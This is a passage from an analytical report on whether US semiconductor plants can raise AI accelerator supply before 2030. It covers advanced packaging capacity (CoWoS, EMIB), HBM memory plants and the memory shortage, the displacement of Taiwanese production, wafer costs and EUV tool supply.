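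The case against a material change in supply before 2030 is stronger for accelerators made directly from US wafers. The central estimate is 5,000 wafers a month, or roughly 60,000 a year, about a tenth of what TSMC's Arizona fabs should start for all products. The indirect effect could well be larger, but it can't be measured from public figures. An order for an accelerator already well into design could still raise the direct figure severalfold. If Intel's unnamed customer is making an accelerator, or Broadcom has been preparing a chip for Taylor without announcing it, test chips should appear during 2027.

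## Packaging: where US-made wafers become AI accelerators

TSMC makes wafers of Blackwell dies in Phoenix but can't yet turn them into accelerators there. All of its advanced packaging lines are in Taiwan, according to TecnoAndroid's Italian-language article *TSMC CoWoS*. Until US packaging plants open, an AI wafer from Arizona adds to the world's supply of accelerators only if a line in Asia has capacity to package it.

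### How CoWoS joins the parts

Each HBM stack exchanges data with the logic die over a thousand or more wires. An ordinary circuit board has no room for wires that fine, so TSMC puts an interposer between the chips and the board. The work has five main steps:

1. TSMC makes the interposers on a silicon wafer. It lays fine wiring on top and adds copper-filled holes, called through-silicon vias, which carry power and signals down through the silicon.
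2. Machines place tested logic dies and HBM stacks on the interposer wafer and solder them to it through thousands of tiny bumps. This is the "chip on wafer" step.
3. TSMC fills the gaps with resin, grinds the back of the wafer until it reaches the vias, and cuts the wafer into separate modules.
4. TSMC or a partner solders each module to a substrate, a small multilayer board that spreads the connections far enough apart to meet the server's circuit board. This is the "on substrate" step.
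5. Testers run the finished package and reject the faulty ones.

A newer version, CoWoS-L, replaces the single sheet of silicon with small silicon bridges set in resin, because very large sheets are hard to make and handle. The research firm DIGITIMES expects more than half of the high-end accelerators shipped in 2027 to use it, according to UDN's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*. (UDN is the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網.)

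### Why larger packages use up capacity

The industry measures CoWoS capacity in wafers per month, and the number of accelerators on each wafer is falling. A full reticle covers 858 square millimetres. The sizes and dates below come from Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap*. The last column is an estimate that assumes square interposers on a 30 cm wafer.

| Interposer size | TSMC's date | Area | Interposers per wafer |
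|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 reticles | in production | 4,700 mm² | about 10 |
| 9.5 reticles | 2027 | 8,200 mm² | about 5 |
| 14 reticles | 2028 | 12,000 mm² | about 3 |

The first figure fits DIGITIMES's forecast for 2027. DIGITIMES expects 26 million high-end accelerators to ship worldwide that year, TSMC to package 85.8% of them, and TSMC's customers to need 2.165 million CoWoS wafers. That is about ten accelerators per wafer, or slightly more, since some of those wafers will carry CPUs.

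If every customer moved from 5.5 to 14 reticles, TSMC would need more than three times its present capacity to package the same number of accelerators. Without added capacity, total computing power would fall far less than the number of accelerators, because each one would contain much more silicon. Large rectangles fit badly on a round wafer, so by the estimates above the usable area per wafer would fall by about a quarter.

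TSMC plans to reduce that waste by replacing the round wafer with a rectangular panel, a method called CoPoS. 张 reports that trial production should start in mid-2027 and volume production in Chiayi, Taiwan, at the end of 2028. A Taiwanese broker thinks it is too early to tell whether volume production will start in 2028 or 2029, according to UDN's *TPU、AWS 需求強勁 法人上修台積電 CoWoS 產能預估*. Either way, CoPoS will package few of the accelerators that ship before 2030.

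### How EMIB differs

Intel's EMIB replaces the interposer with small silicon bridges set into the substrate, under the edges where two chips meet. The chips sit directly on the substrate. Only the links between neighbouring chips need very fine wiring, so EMIB uses much less silicon per package. Manufacturers also make substrates in rectangular panels, which suits large packages. The newest version, EMIB-T, adds vias through the bridges so that power can reach the chips above them.

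According to TecnoAndroid, CoWoS is better suited to the most power-hungry chips because its denser connections carry more data with less delay, while EMIB-T is a good fit for the custom chips that Google and Amazon design. EMIB also shifts more of the difficulty to the substrate. Substrate makers are short of materials from Japan, so Intel can't avoid the shortage entirely.

Intel has yet to prove EMIB-T at the largest sizes. TSMC's Wei said in October that he didn't believe anyone except TSMC could mass-produce packages five times the size of a reticle, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSMC CEO Hints Company Could Back Up Customers*. He also hinted that TSMC would help customers who had chosen EMIB-T if Intel could not supply enough. Wei competes with Intel, but his customers' packages give him a good view of what is in production. Intel's Tan said in July that EMIB-T was meeting its yield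 and reliability targets and that Intel was preparing for customers' 2027 products.

### World capacity and the shortage

TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity, and estimates for the same year differ by tens of thousands of wafers a month. The table compares 张's June report and the Taiwanese broker's June forecast with two later estimates. UDN's *台積電 CoWoS 產能擴產仍無法跟上 AI 需求 訂單外溢非台積電陣營* gives a September forecast, and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* gives the October figures, which TrendForce had collected from industry sources.

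| Estimate | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 张, June | 120,000–140,000 | – | – |
| UDN, June | – | 180,000 (year-end) | 220,000 (year-end) |
| UDN, September | 130,000 (year-end) | – | 260,000 (year-end) |
| Tom's Hardware, October | 106,000 | 227,000 | – |

TSMC forecasts that capacity will grow more than 80% a year through 2027. At that rate, the two estimates for 2027 imply a capacity of roughly 55,000 to 70,000 wafers a month in 2025.

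Part of the spread may come from comparing annual averages with year-end capacity. The 2027 figure of 227,000 still looks high, because capacity would have to more than double in a year. Tom's Hardware describes it as a target. Earlier in 2026, TrendForce expected TSMC to expand capacity by a little over 60% in 2027, which would bring it to between 170,000 and 210,000.

Other companies are adding capacity too. DIGITIMES expects Taiwan's ASE, the largest independent packaging company, to have similar capacity for 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2027, and its US rival Amkor to have capacity for 20,000. The analysts UDN cited in September expected ASE, Amkor and others to have a combined capacity equivalent to 110,000 CoWoS wafers a month by the end of 2028.

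张 reports that in June, analysts estimated packaging supply was about 20% short of demand and expected the gap to halve by the end of the year. But on TSMC's October call, Wei said the company still struggled to meet CoWoS demand in full despite large expansions every year, according to NOWNEWS.

The forecasts for 2027 suggest a smaller shortage, or none. DIGITIMES expects TSMC's customers to need an average of 180,000 wafers a month that year. If capacity rises steadily from 130,000 to between 180,000 and 227,000, it will average 155,000 to 179,000, up to 14% below demand. The gap could be larger, because DIGITIMES assumes some customers will take their CPUs to ASE and Amkor once TSMC is full.

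Testing could limit output even with enough packaging lines. Blackwell reportedly takes three to four times as long to test as Hopper, Nvidia's previous generation, and Rubin could take up to seven times as long. TSMC said in July that testers were in short supply and that it was spending more on them.

More packaging alone wouldn't end the chip shortage, because 3-nanometre wafers are scarce too. The research firm SemiAnalysis calculated that TSMC could make about 700,000 more Rubin processors by giving them a quarter of the 3-nanometre wafers now used for phones, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*. Those processors would also need packaging and memory.

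### The detour through Taiwan

AI wafers from Phoenix are flown to Taiwan, where TSMC packages their dies with memory. The finished accelerators then go to server makers, many of which assemble in Asia. Reuters' *TSMC plans to open chip packaging plant in Arizona by 2029* (2026) reports that many of the chips Apple and Nvidia buy from Arizona are sent to Taiwan for packaging.

TSMC hasn't published how long the trip takes. A direct flight takes less than a day, so a week should be enough for the flight, handling and customs. Freight costs little compared with the value of the cargo. At $20,000 a wafer, a box of 25 is worth $500,000 and weighs less than 10 kg.

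Sending Arizona's wafers to Taiwan for packaging delays chips but barely reduces how many are finished before 2030. Once wafers arrive daily, they leave the packaging lines in Taiwan at the same rate as they would in Phoenix. The only output lost is what is still in transit at the end of 2029. If transit takes a week, that is about 11,000 wafers of all kinds, or 2% of Arizona's production that year under the central estimate. The net loss would be smaller, because packaging in Arizona would also involve a delay while memory stacks travelled from Asia.

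Competition for packaging reduces the number of chips. Dies from Phoenix and Tainan need the same packaging lines, so when those lines are full, extra Arizona wafers either wait or displace Taiwanese ones. Moving the lines to Arizona would help only if it also increased their total number.

Customers have other reasons to want US packaging. Chips that return to the United States from Taiwan face a tariff of at least 15%, according to UDN's *台積電首揭亞利桑那州先進封裝廠2029啟用 為海外首座先進封裝廠*. An accelerator with a US-made die would also still depend on Taiwan in a crisis if it were packaged there.

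### Packaging plants in the United States

| Project | Methods | First production | Accelerators in volume by the end of 2029? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Phoenix | CoWoS and SoIC | "before 2029" | a modest number, if it opens on time |
| Amkor, Arizona | InFO, last stage of CoWoS | early 2028 | possibly, but mostly as a partner for the last stage |
| SPIL, Arizona | last stage of CoWoS | no date found | unlikely to matter |
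| Intel, New Mexico | EMIB and Foveros | already operating | probably |
| GlobalFoundries, US | interposers only | first half of 2028 | no, supplies parts to CoWoS lines |

None of the sources gives the capacity of any of these sites, so every estimate of their output needs an assumption about size.

**TSMC** applied for permits for its first Arizona packaging plant in January 2026 and had begun construction by April. Zhang told Reuters in April that the goal was to offer CoWoS and 3D chip stacking there "before 2029". TSMC's stacking method, SoIC, bonds one die directly on top of another. UDN reports that TSMC first planned to use panels in Arizona but changed the plan because Nvidia and AMD wanted CoWoS and SoIC.

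TSMC's December statement gave no dates for packaging lines and did not specify which chips they would handle, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). The April goal is therefore the best available date, and it leaves very little time before 2030. Wafers must enter the plant by the end of October 2029 to add to supply before 2030. With a ramp of 12 to 18 months, the plant would deliver the equivalent of three to four months of full-capacity output by then if it opened in January 2029, and less than one month if it opened in July.

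If the plant opens in January 2029 and can eventually process 20,000 wafers a month, it would produce roughly 300,000 to 800,000 accelerators before 2030, at five to ten per wafer. DIGITIMES expects that same monthly capacity from all of Amkor at the end of 2027. The plant's output would equal 1–3% of the 26 million accelerators DIGITIMES expects in 2027, and a smaller share of 2029 global shipments.

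The September forecast in UDN is hard to reconcile with these dates. It projects that TSMC will double its capacity by the end of 2028, with much of the growth in Arizona, but a plant that opens just before 2029 could add almost nothing by then. The analysts may have counted the plant's planned capacity as if it were already in use.

TSMC's later packaging plants in Arizona will come too late to affect AI chip supply before 2030, however many it builds. Arizona Commerce Authority's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* (2026) lists two packaging plants in the whole plan. HotHardware's *TSMC May Build 12 Arizona Chip Fabs And 4 Packaging Plants* cites an unconfirmed DIGITIMES report from April that mentioned four.

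Amkor is building its Arizona plant with Apple and Nvidia as partners. It expects to finish the building by mid-2027 and start production by early 2028, about a year before TSMC. If production takes 18 months to ramp up, the plant would produce about 11 months' worth of full-capacity output before the October 2029 cut-off.

Much of that output may not be accelerators. UDN expects Amkor to handle InFO, the TSMC method that Apple uses for its processors, and to join SPIL, a subsidiary of ASE, in providing the "on substrate" stage of CoWoS. That stage comes after the dies and memory have been mounted on an interposer. Until TSMC's own packaging plant opens, Arizona dies would have to be flown to Taiwan for mounting and then back to Amkor for the "on substrate" stage.

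Amkor has its own packaging method, S-Connect, which AMD plans to use for some of its next server CPUs. Nvidia could choose something similar for accelerators made in Arizona, but neither company has announced that. Amkor and TSMC agreed in 2024 to bring some of TSMC's methods to Arizona, and in April 2026 Zhang said there were "still some moving parts". If Amkor also gets the "chip on wafer" step in the talks, its plant could become the first in Arizona to finish accelerators in volume.

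Intel already has an advanced packaging plant in Rio Rancho, New Mexico, which opened in January 2024 and handles both EMIB and Foveros, Intel's method of stacking dies. The analysts UDN cited in September expect Intel's EMIB-T capacity to equal 15,000–20,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2027 and 40,000–45,000 in 2028. The 2028 figure is 15–20% of the forecasts for TSMC at the end of that year.

DIGITIMES expects Amazon to package some of its Trainium 3 accelerators with EMIB-M, an older version of EMIB, in the first half of 2027. It expects Google to use EMIB-T for its TPU v9 in the first half of 2028.

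The forecasts do not divide Intel's capacity between New Mexico and its plants abroad, including those in Malaysia. If half of the 2028 capacity were in the United States, Intel could finish roughly 1.2 to 2.5 million accelerators a year there, again assuming five to ten per wafer. That share is a guess, and new packaging methods often ramp up more slowly than planned. Even so, Intel is the company most likely to finish accelerators in volume in the United States before 2030.

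GlobalFoundries agreed in October to make silicon interposers for TSMC in the United States under a five-year, $2 billion contract. Production should ramp up in the first half of 2028. This will help if interposers run short, but a CoWoS line still has to do the rest of the packaging.

### Whether packaging could help sooner than fabs

Packaging plants are simpler and cheaper than leading-edge fabs. They don't need extreme-ultraviolet scanners, and wafers pass through them in weeks instead of months. TSMC will spend 10–20% of its 2026 capital budget, or about $6–13 billion, on packaging, testing, masks and some smaller items, compared with 70–80% on advanced wafer production. Building packaging plants in the United States might therefore ease the shortage sooner than building fabs there.

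The construction dates in Arizona only weakly support that idea. TSMC started building its packaging plant there between January and April 2026. If the plant opens at the end of 2028, it will have taken 32 to 35 months, compared with 38 to 41 months from groundbreaking to expected production for the third Arizona fab. That is only three to nine months faster, even though Reuters describes the packaging plant as part of an existing facility. But UDN suggests that TSMC timed the plant to follow its first Arizona fabs, so the company may not be building as fast as it could.

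Equipping a packaging plant isn't much faster than equipping a wafer fab either. TrendForce reported that TSMC was installing equipment in one packaging plant in Chiayi in December 2025 and planned to start production in 2026. The Next Web's *TSMC breaks ground on more advanced packaging fabs in Chiayi* reports that two plants there were in mass production by August 2026. That suggests production began about nine months or less after the tools went in, close to the nine to twelve months TSMC plans for its second Arizona fab. Equipment also takes longer to arrive, up to eight months instead of the previous three to six.

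The main advantage is a later deadline. A fab must start its last useful wafers by June 2029, while a packaging line has until October. A packaging plant with an 18-month ramp could open as late as the end of October 2028 and still deliver four months' worth of full output before 2030. That is nearly four months later than a fab could open. If an existing plant has empty floor space, a decision to buy more tools could be made as late as the second half of 2028 and still add output before 2030.

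But TSMC can also expand packaging quickly in Taiwan, where it is adding three more plants in Chiayi. Wei said in July that TSMC moves money between wafer production and packaging depending on where the bottleneck is. It can fix a packaging shortage faster than a wafer shortage, so packaging is less likely to be the scarcest stage by the time new US plants open in 2028 and 2029. However, CoWoS has been in short supply since 2023 despite very fast growth, and larger packages will keep using up new capacity.

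TSMC's second Arizona fab is due to start in 2027, before either of the new Arizona packaging plants, but Intel's New Mexico packaging plant is already running. If Intel can expand capacity there in 2027 and 2028, it could ease the packaging shortage before most of Arizona's new wafers arrive. At first, many of the dies packaged there would probably come from Taiwan.

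## High-bandwidth memory from US plants

Every packaging line needs HBM stacks to place beside the logic dies. SK Hynix and Samsung, both based in South Korea, and US-based Micron make nearly all of the world's HBM. None of the three yet makes it in volume at a US plant.

### How manufacturers make HBM

An HBM stack is a pile of DRAM dies (DRAM is the working memory in any computer) on top of one logic die. The work has five stages:

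1. A memory fab makes DRAM wafers. Besides the usual memory cells, each die has through-silicon vias, like those in a CoWoS interposer.
2. Machines fix each wafer to a carrier and grind its back until the silicon is 50 micrometres thick or less. It starts at nearly 800.
3. Testers pick out the good dies, and machines stack 8, 12 or 16 of them, joining the vias through tiny solder bumps.
4. The stack goes on a base die, a logic chip that manages traffic between the memory and the accelerator. Some base dies now come from TSMC.
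5. The manufacturer fills the gaps with resin and tests the finished stack.

Only the first stage needs a memory fab. A packaging plant can do the rest, even on another continent. A company that announces an "HBM plant" may therefore not plan to make any memory chips there.

A gigabyte of HBM uses more wafer area than a gigabyte of ordinary memory. The vias and the wide connection to the accelerator take up room on each die. Stacking also wastes good dies, because one bad layer usually ruins the stack. If each of 12 layers goes on correctly 99% of the time, 89% of the stacks work (0.99¹²). At 98% per layer, only 78% do.

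The industry calls the difference in wafer use the trade ratio. A commonly cited figure for HBM3E, the generation before the current HBM4, is about three, meaning that each gigabyte of HBM takes as much wafer area as three gigabytes of ordinary DRAM. The ratio rises with every generation, according to Micron's June 2026 earnings call. Nvidia's Rubin accelerator carries 288 gigabytes of HBM4. Even at a ratio of three, the wafer area used for that memory could have produced enough ordinary DRAM for 54 laptops with 16 gigabytes each.

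### The shortage in late 2026

Memory of all kinds is scarce, which has raised prices. Micron's revenue in the quarter to early September was almost five times its level a year earlier, and its gross margin reached 87%, according to Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026). SK Hynix had record quarterly revenue of $78.3 billion, according to Ganglani's *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (2026).

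The three companies expect the shortage to last for different lengths of time:

- **SK Hynix** expects demand to exceed supply through 2030, according to its October results, which TechRadar's *RAM 'demand exceeding supply to persist through 2030' warns SK Hynix* quotes. In July its chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, said 2027 would be the worst year, according to Roach (2026), in *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*.
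- **Samsung** expects the shortage to last until at least 2028, according to 24tv.ua's *SK Hynix сказали, коли закінчиться дефіцит оперативної пам’яті*, a Ukrainian-language report.
- **Micron** gives no end date. In June its chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, expected supply to improve gradually in 2028 but could not say when it would catch up with demand. By the end of September he expected the market to be much tighter in the company's 2027 and 2028 fiscal years than in 2026, according to 鲍奕龙 (2026), in *美光电话会*, a Chinese-language report on Micron's earnings call.

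These companies profit from high prices and have investors to reassure, as TechRadar points out, so their contracts are better evidence than their forecasts. Micron had signed 26 long-term supply agreements by September, up from 16 in June. Customers must pay for the agreed volumes even if they don't take them, and have backed the agreements with $32 billion in financial commitments, mostly cash deposits. These terms make it much riskier for customers to order more than they need. Customers have committed to more than 75% of Micron's 2027 output, and SK Hynix has long-term contracts for over half of its planned capacity in 2027 and 2028.

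It is less clear that HBM is scarcer than other memory. Micron said in September that large HBM price rises for 2027 would narrow the gap between its margins on HBM and on ordinary DRAM. HBM must have been less profitable, so memory makers had a reason to put wafers into server and laptop memory instead. Accelerator designers can afford to outbid laptop makers, but much HBM is sold under contracts signed well in advance, so its price adjusts slowly.

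### What the US plants will make, and when

The last column of the table gives each plant's estimated share of the HBM in accelerators shipped worldwide in 2029. The companies haven't published the figures needed to calculate these shares, so the estimates depend on assumptions explained below.

| Plant | What it does | Earlier dates for first output | Current date | Share of world HBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
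| Micron, Boise, Idaho, first fab | memory wafers | second half of 2027 | mid-2027 | 1–2%, or about 5% if it made only HBM |
| Micron, Boise, second fab | memory wafers | none found | after 2028 | almost none |
| Micron, Clay, New York, first fab | memory wafers | 2028 | 2030 | none |
| Micron, Manassas, Virginia | memory wafers, older process | – | already producing | none directly |
| SK Hynix, West Lafayette, Indiana | stacks HBM | second half of 2028 | second half of 2029 | well under 1% |

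Micron's Idaho fab matters most before 2030. When Micron announced the fab in 2022, it planned to open the first cleanroom space in 2025. In September 2025 Micron expected the first wafers in the second half of 2027, and three months later it brought that forward to mid-2027, according to MarketBeat (2025). The fab is still behind its original schedule.

The first Idaho wafers may not go into HBM. Micron will start its next DRAM process, 1-delta, in Boise in the second half of 2027, according to Hardwareluxx's *Micron zu 4F²-Zellen, neuer 1δ-Fertigung und Nutzung von High-NA EUV*. Tom's Hardware's *Micron details ambitious DRAM and NAND roadmap* reports that the HBM planned for that process is HBM5. Accelerators that use HBM5 may not ship in volume before 2030. Idaho can still help HBM supply by making ordinary memory, which would let Micron use more of its Asian wafers for HBM. Micron stacks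 its HBM in Asia, so it would have to ship any Idaho wafers for HBM there first.

Micron is also speeding up its second Idaho fab and has moved some of its CHIPS Act money there from New York, according to Tom's Hardware (2025). In September 2026 it raised its capital budget again, mainly for construction. According to Asianet Newsable's *MU Stock Drops After Hours*, Mehrotra said most of the extra construction money would bring cleanrooms forward to "late calendar 2028 and beyond". A cleanroom that opens in December 2028 would probably need until late 2029 to start volume production. A memory wafer spends about four months in the fab and another month in stacking and testing, and the stack must reach a packaging line by the end of October 2029. The last wafers that can meet that deadline start around the end of May 2029, too early for the second fab.

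The **New York** project has slipped furthest. Micron first planned to break ground in June 2024 and had postponed that four times by mid-2025, the last time because of the environmental review, according to TrendForce. Permitting therefore delayed this project, whereas companies mostly gave other reasons for delays to the logic fabs in Arizona, Texas and Ohio. The first fab's opening date moved from 2028 to 2030 in the final review in November 2025. Micron cited other companies' experience building new US fabs, Construction Dive reports. The second fab moved from late 2030 to late 2033, according to Construction Owners.

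Sources disagree about the construction period. The Central New York Business Journal says work on the first fab will last until the third quarter of 2030, while Tom's Hardware says Micron will finish the building in 2028 and open it around 2030. Slides that Micron (2026) showed local officials in May also give 2030 as the date of the first finished wafer. Work has since gone faster than planned. *Micron commits $250 billion to US chip buildout* (Chen, 2026) reports that Micron broke ground on the fab ahead of schedule, and New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, called the project "months ahead of schedule" in an October release from Micron. The fab would have to start production about a year earlier than planned to make even a few wafers in time for 2029 accelerators.

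Micron is modernising its **Virginia** plant, which has made memory for years. It recently began making DRAM there on its 1-alpha process, which is three generations behind 1-delta and older than the processes it uses for current HBM. These wafers can supply cars and industrial equipment, which may free a small amount of newer capacity elsewhere.

SK Hynix will stack memory dies at its Indiana plant (Chen, *SK Hynix breaks ground on US$4 billion Indiana plant*, 2026). It will not make the wafers there, and they will presumably come from South Korea. When SK Hynix announced the plant in 2024, it planned to start production in the second half of 2028. Construction began only in March 2026, and the cleanroom is due in October 2028 (The Korea Times, *HanmiGlobal manages SK hynix HBM plant construction in Indiana*, 2026). Mass production should follow in the second half of 2029 (Evertiq, *SK hynix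 breaks ground on $4 billion packaging facility in Indiana*, 2026).

A US fab for SK Hynix's own memory wafers is only a possibility. The company has reportedly talked with Intel about leasing space at Intel's Ohio site or forming a joint venture, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix reportedly discussing US memory chip manufacturing with Intel*. Neither company has confirmed the talks, and the Ohio site won't open before 2030.

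Micron's target of making 40% of its DRAM in the United States has little bearing on supply before 2030. Chen calls it a long-term goal, and Micron's latest US investment plan, worth more than $250 billion, runs to 2035. The target also covers only Micron's own output, and Micron is the smallest of the three big DRAM makers.

### Memory for one million accelerators

A Rubin accelerator uses eight HBM4 stacks of 36 gigabytes, each containing 12 DRAM dies. S&P Global (2026) reports that Micron began shipping HBM4 for this generation in March 2026. One million Rubins need:

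- 1 million × 8 = 8 million stacks
- 8 million × 12 = 96 million DRAM dies

If each die measures about 130 square millimetres, a wafer holds about 480. If two-thirds of those dies end up in working stacks, each wafer supplies 320, and one million Rubins need about 300,000 memory wafers, or 25,000 a month for a year. The monthly figure would be about 28,000 if 60% of the dies were usable, or about 21,000 if 80% were.

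Micron hasn't published a wafer capacity for Idaho. Its New York fabs will each have 600,000 square feet of cleanroom, according to the US agency NIST. A DRAM fab of that size could plausibly start 50,000 to 100,000 wafers a month. If the first Idaho fab is similar and averages 50,000 a month during the year whose wafers go into 2029 shipments, it could supply enough HBM for two million Rubins by making nothing else. If only a quarter of its wafers went to HBM, or freed other Micron lines to make the same amount, that would be enough for 500,000.

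World demand for HBM is far larger than Idaho's output would be. DIGITIMES forecasts 26 million high-end accelerators in 2027. If they average six HBM stacks each, they would need about 156 million stacks, which would take about 490,000 memory wafers a month. If HBM output then grows 30–50% a year, the world will need 820,000 to 1.1 million wafers a month in 2029. Idaho's 12,500 would be 1–2% of that, and the full 50,000 would be about 5%.

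The Indiana plant has even less time to contribute. The estimates here assume that it can eventually produce 10 million stacks a year, enough for 1.25 million Rubin accelerators. If mass production begins on 1 July 2029 and rises evenly to that rate over 12 months, the plant will finish about 560,000 stacks by the end of October, enough for 70,000 accelerators. If production begins in October, it will finish enough for only about 4,000.

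### What a memory shortage would do to Arizona's wafers

If HBM is the scarcest part in 2029, extra logic wafers from Arizona will not add any accelerators that year, though customers might use dies from Phoenix in place of dies from Tainan. In that case, 12,500 memory wafers a month from Idaho could add half a million accelerators.

Accelerator designers could partly get around the limit by using less memory in each product. With six stacks instead of eight, the same supply of HBM would equip a third more accelerators. Each would hold a smaller AI model, though, and a design planned for eight stacks doesn't always work well with six. Customers could also store logic dies until memory arrives. Dies made in 2028 could still add to the supply of AI chips before 2030 if HBM became easier to get in 2029, but any still in storage at the end of 2029 would miss that deadline.

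TSMC could use the spare wafers for other products, but that would help less than usual in a general memory shortage, because phones and server CPUs need DRAM too.

### Could memory supply catch up before 2029?

A rally in memory shares stalled in July 2026 as investors began to take seriously the possibility that record spending would lead to oversupply, according to *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026). High prices in 2017–2018 and 2021 encouraged memory makers to overbuild, and both times prices collapsed within about two years.

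New Korean capacity will also arrive well before most of the US plants. SK Hynix will open the first cleanroom of its new DRAM fab in Yongin in February 2027, three months early, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Inside SK hynix’s $655 million chip test bed*. If tool installation takes nine to twelve months, the fab will start volume production around the start of 2028, and the first cleanroom could be close to full output by mid-2029. Supply would catch up with demand sooner if data-centre building slowed.

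Mehrotra, however, said in September that he saw no point at which supply and demand would balance, even with the industry's planned cleanrooms. Samsung and SK Hynix also expect the shortage to last for years because advanced memory is becoming harder to make (Wang, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years*). The long-term contracts partly support these forecasts, since they show that buyers expect to need the memory. But buyers can be wrong, and a take-or-pay contract protects the seller's income without creating demand for accelerators.

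A general memory shortage that lasts into 2029 looks more likely than a glut. HBM supply could still grow enough to meet accelerator demand, because memory makers can move wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM if accelerator designers pay enough. Adding the equipment for vias and stacking would take time, but much less than building a fab. HBM is therefore more likely to limit accelerator output in 2027 than in 2029, when Arizona's fabs will produce far more wafers.

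## Whether US fabs add chips or move production from Taiwan

A wafer made in Phoenix raises the US share of chip production, but it raises world supply only if TSMC would not otherwise have made it in Taiwan. Some US officials would be satisfied if production moved from Taiwan without increasing overall. When Lutnick floated his 50-50 split in 2025, he pointed out that 95% of the chips the United States depends on come from Taiwan, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Pulls Arizona Third Fab to 2027, Ahead by One Year* (2025). But buyers who can't get enough accelerators need more chips, wherever they are made.

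### The substitution argument

Suppose TSMC has a fixed budget, a fixed number of engineers and a fixed supply of machines. Whatever it uses in Arizona it can't use in Tainan, so a US fab takes the place of a Taiwanese one and the world gains nothing. More generally:

net addition = Q × (1 − d)

How much a US fab adds to supply depends on the displacement rate, the number of wafers the company gives up elsewhere for each wafer it makes in the United States. If the rate is 1, the fab adds nothing to the company's total output. If it is 0.4, 60% of the fab's output is extra.

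Each US wafer can also displace more than one Taiwanese wafer, in which case the US fab reduces world supply. If total spending is fixed and a US wafer costs 30% more to make, it displaces 1.3 Taiwanese wafers. Slow installation also reduces supply. TSMC's first Arizona fab took about two years from the first tools to volume production. If the same tools would have been working in Taiwan after one year, installing them in Arizona cost the world a year of their output.

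The argument holds even if only one input is fixed. If TSMC couldn't buy more machines, its Arizona fabs would add nothing to the total chip supply, even with unlimited cash.

### Money

TSMC's budget isn't fixed. In July 2026 it raised its capital budget for the year from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion, and Huang said the company "will not hesitate to invest" while there are business opportunities. Part of the increase covers higher tool prices rather than extra capacity.

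TSMC could afford to spend more, so its spending in Phoenix doesn't have to come out of its budget for Tainan. Its operations brought in about NT$1.7 trillion ($53 billion) in cash over the second and third quarters of 2026, according to figures from TSMC and 张. It spent 55% of that on plants and equipment and had about NT$450 billion left after paying dividends.

However, TSMC also limits its own expansion by planning only enough capacity to meet its forecast of demand, because empty fabs would cause huge losses. If that forecast determines total capacity, each wafer planned for Phoenix means one fewer planned for Taiwan, however much cash the company has. This is the most convincing argument that the first Arizona fab, which TSMC planned in 2020, well before the current shortage, replaced capacity in Taiwan.

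The argument that US fabs merely move production from Taiwan is less convincing for decisions made in 2026. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in July that the company was doing "everything we can, wherever we can, however we can" to support customers. If TSMC is building as fast as it can at every site, another site adds some capacity, provided TSMC can equip it.

### What a US wafer costs

TSMC expects its overseas fabs to reduce its gross margin by 3 to 4 percentage points in the coming years. Independent estimates of the US cost difference measure different things. The price forecast in the last row comes from analysts cited in TrendForce's *TSMC's 2nd Arizona Fab Reportedly to Install 3nm Gear in 3Q26* (2025).

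| What the estimate covers | United States compared with Taiwan | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Building a fab | about twice the cost | Exyte |
| Running TSMC's Arizona fab | 30% more | press reports in early 2025 |
| Processing one wafer there | less than 10% more | TechInsights, a research firm, in 2025 |
| Chips that AMD buys from there | 5–20% more | Lisa Su, in 2025 |
| Price rise at TSMC's US fabs in 2026 | possibly more than 10% | analysts, in 2025 |

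These figures conflict less than they seem to. The shell accounts for 20–40% of a fab's cost by VerWey's figures, and tools cost roughly the same everywhere. Doubling the cost of the shell therefore makes the whole fab 20–40% more expensive. If depreciation of the fab and its tools is about half the cost of a wafer, that adds 10–20% to the cost of each wafer, before counting any difference in wages or materials. A total difference in wafer cost of 10–30% is a reasonable estimate.

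TSMC's margin forecast seems to imply a much larger difference, but it reflects the cost of expanding quickly abroad more than the long-run cost of a US wafer. The company expects overseas fabs to take almost 2 points off its gross margin in 2026, or roughly $3.5 billion on revenue of about $176 billion. If that cost came entirely from the first Arizona fab's 240,000 or so wafers a year, each would cost about $14,600 more than a Taiwanese one, which is hard to believe when N3 and N2 wafers reportedly sell for $20,000–30,000. The $3.5 billion must also include the costs of TSMC's other overseas fabs and of starting up new ones. New fabs reduce margins in Taiwan too, as N2 is doing now.

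The effect has also been smaller than TSMC first expected. In October 2025 the company cut its estimate for that year from 2–3 percentage points of gross margin to 1–2, according to a transcript from Stock Alarm, a market data site. TSMC attributed the change to its larger overall scale. With a gross margin of around 66%, it can absorb a loss of 3 or 4 points, and customers who can't get enough wafers will probably pay part of the difference.

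### Machines

Only the Dutch company ASML makes extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) scanners, which are essential for making current AI chips in volume. It shipped 48 in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. Jacobs's *ASML plans to build at least 60 EUV machines this year* reports that ASML expects to make at least 60 in 2026 and will then expand its capacity to at least 80 a year. Jacobs calls the 2026 figure a 36% increase, which implies that ASML sold 44 in 2025. The counts may differ because ASML can ship a machine in one year and record the sale in the next.

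Even with its larger output, ASML expects demand for its lithography machines to exceed its capacity in 2027 and 2028, and some customers already want to place orders for 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity*. TSMC will need most of the tools for its second and third Arizona fabs in those two years.

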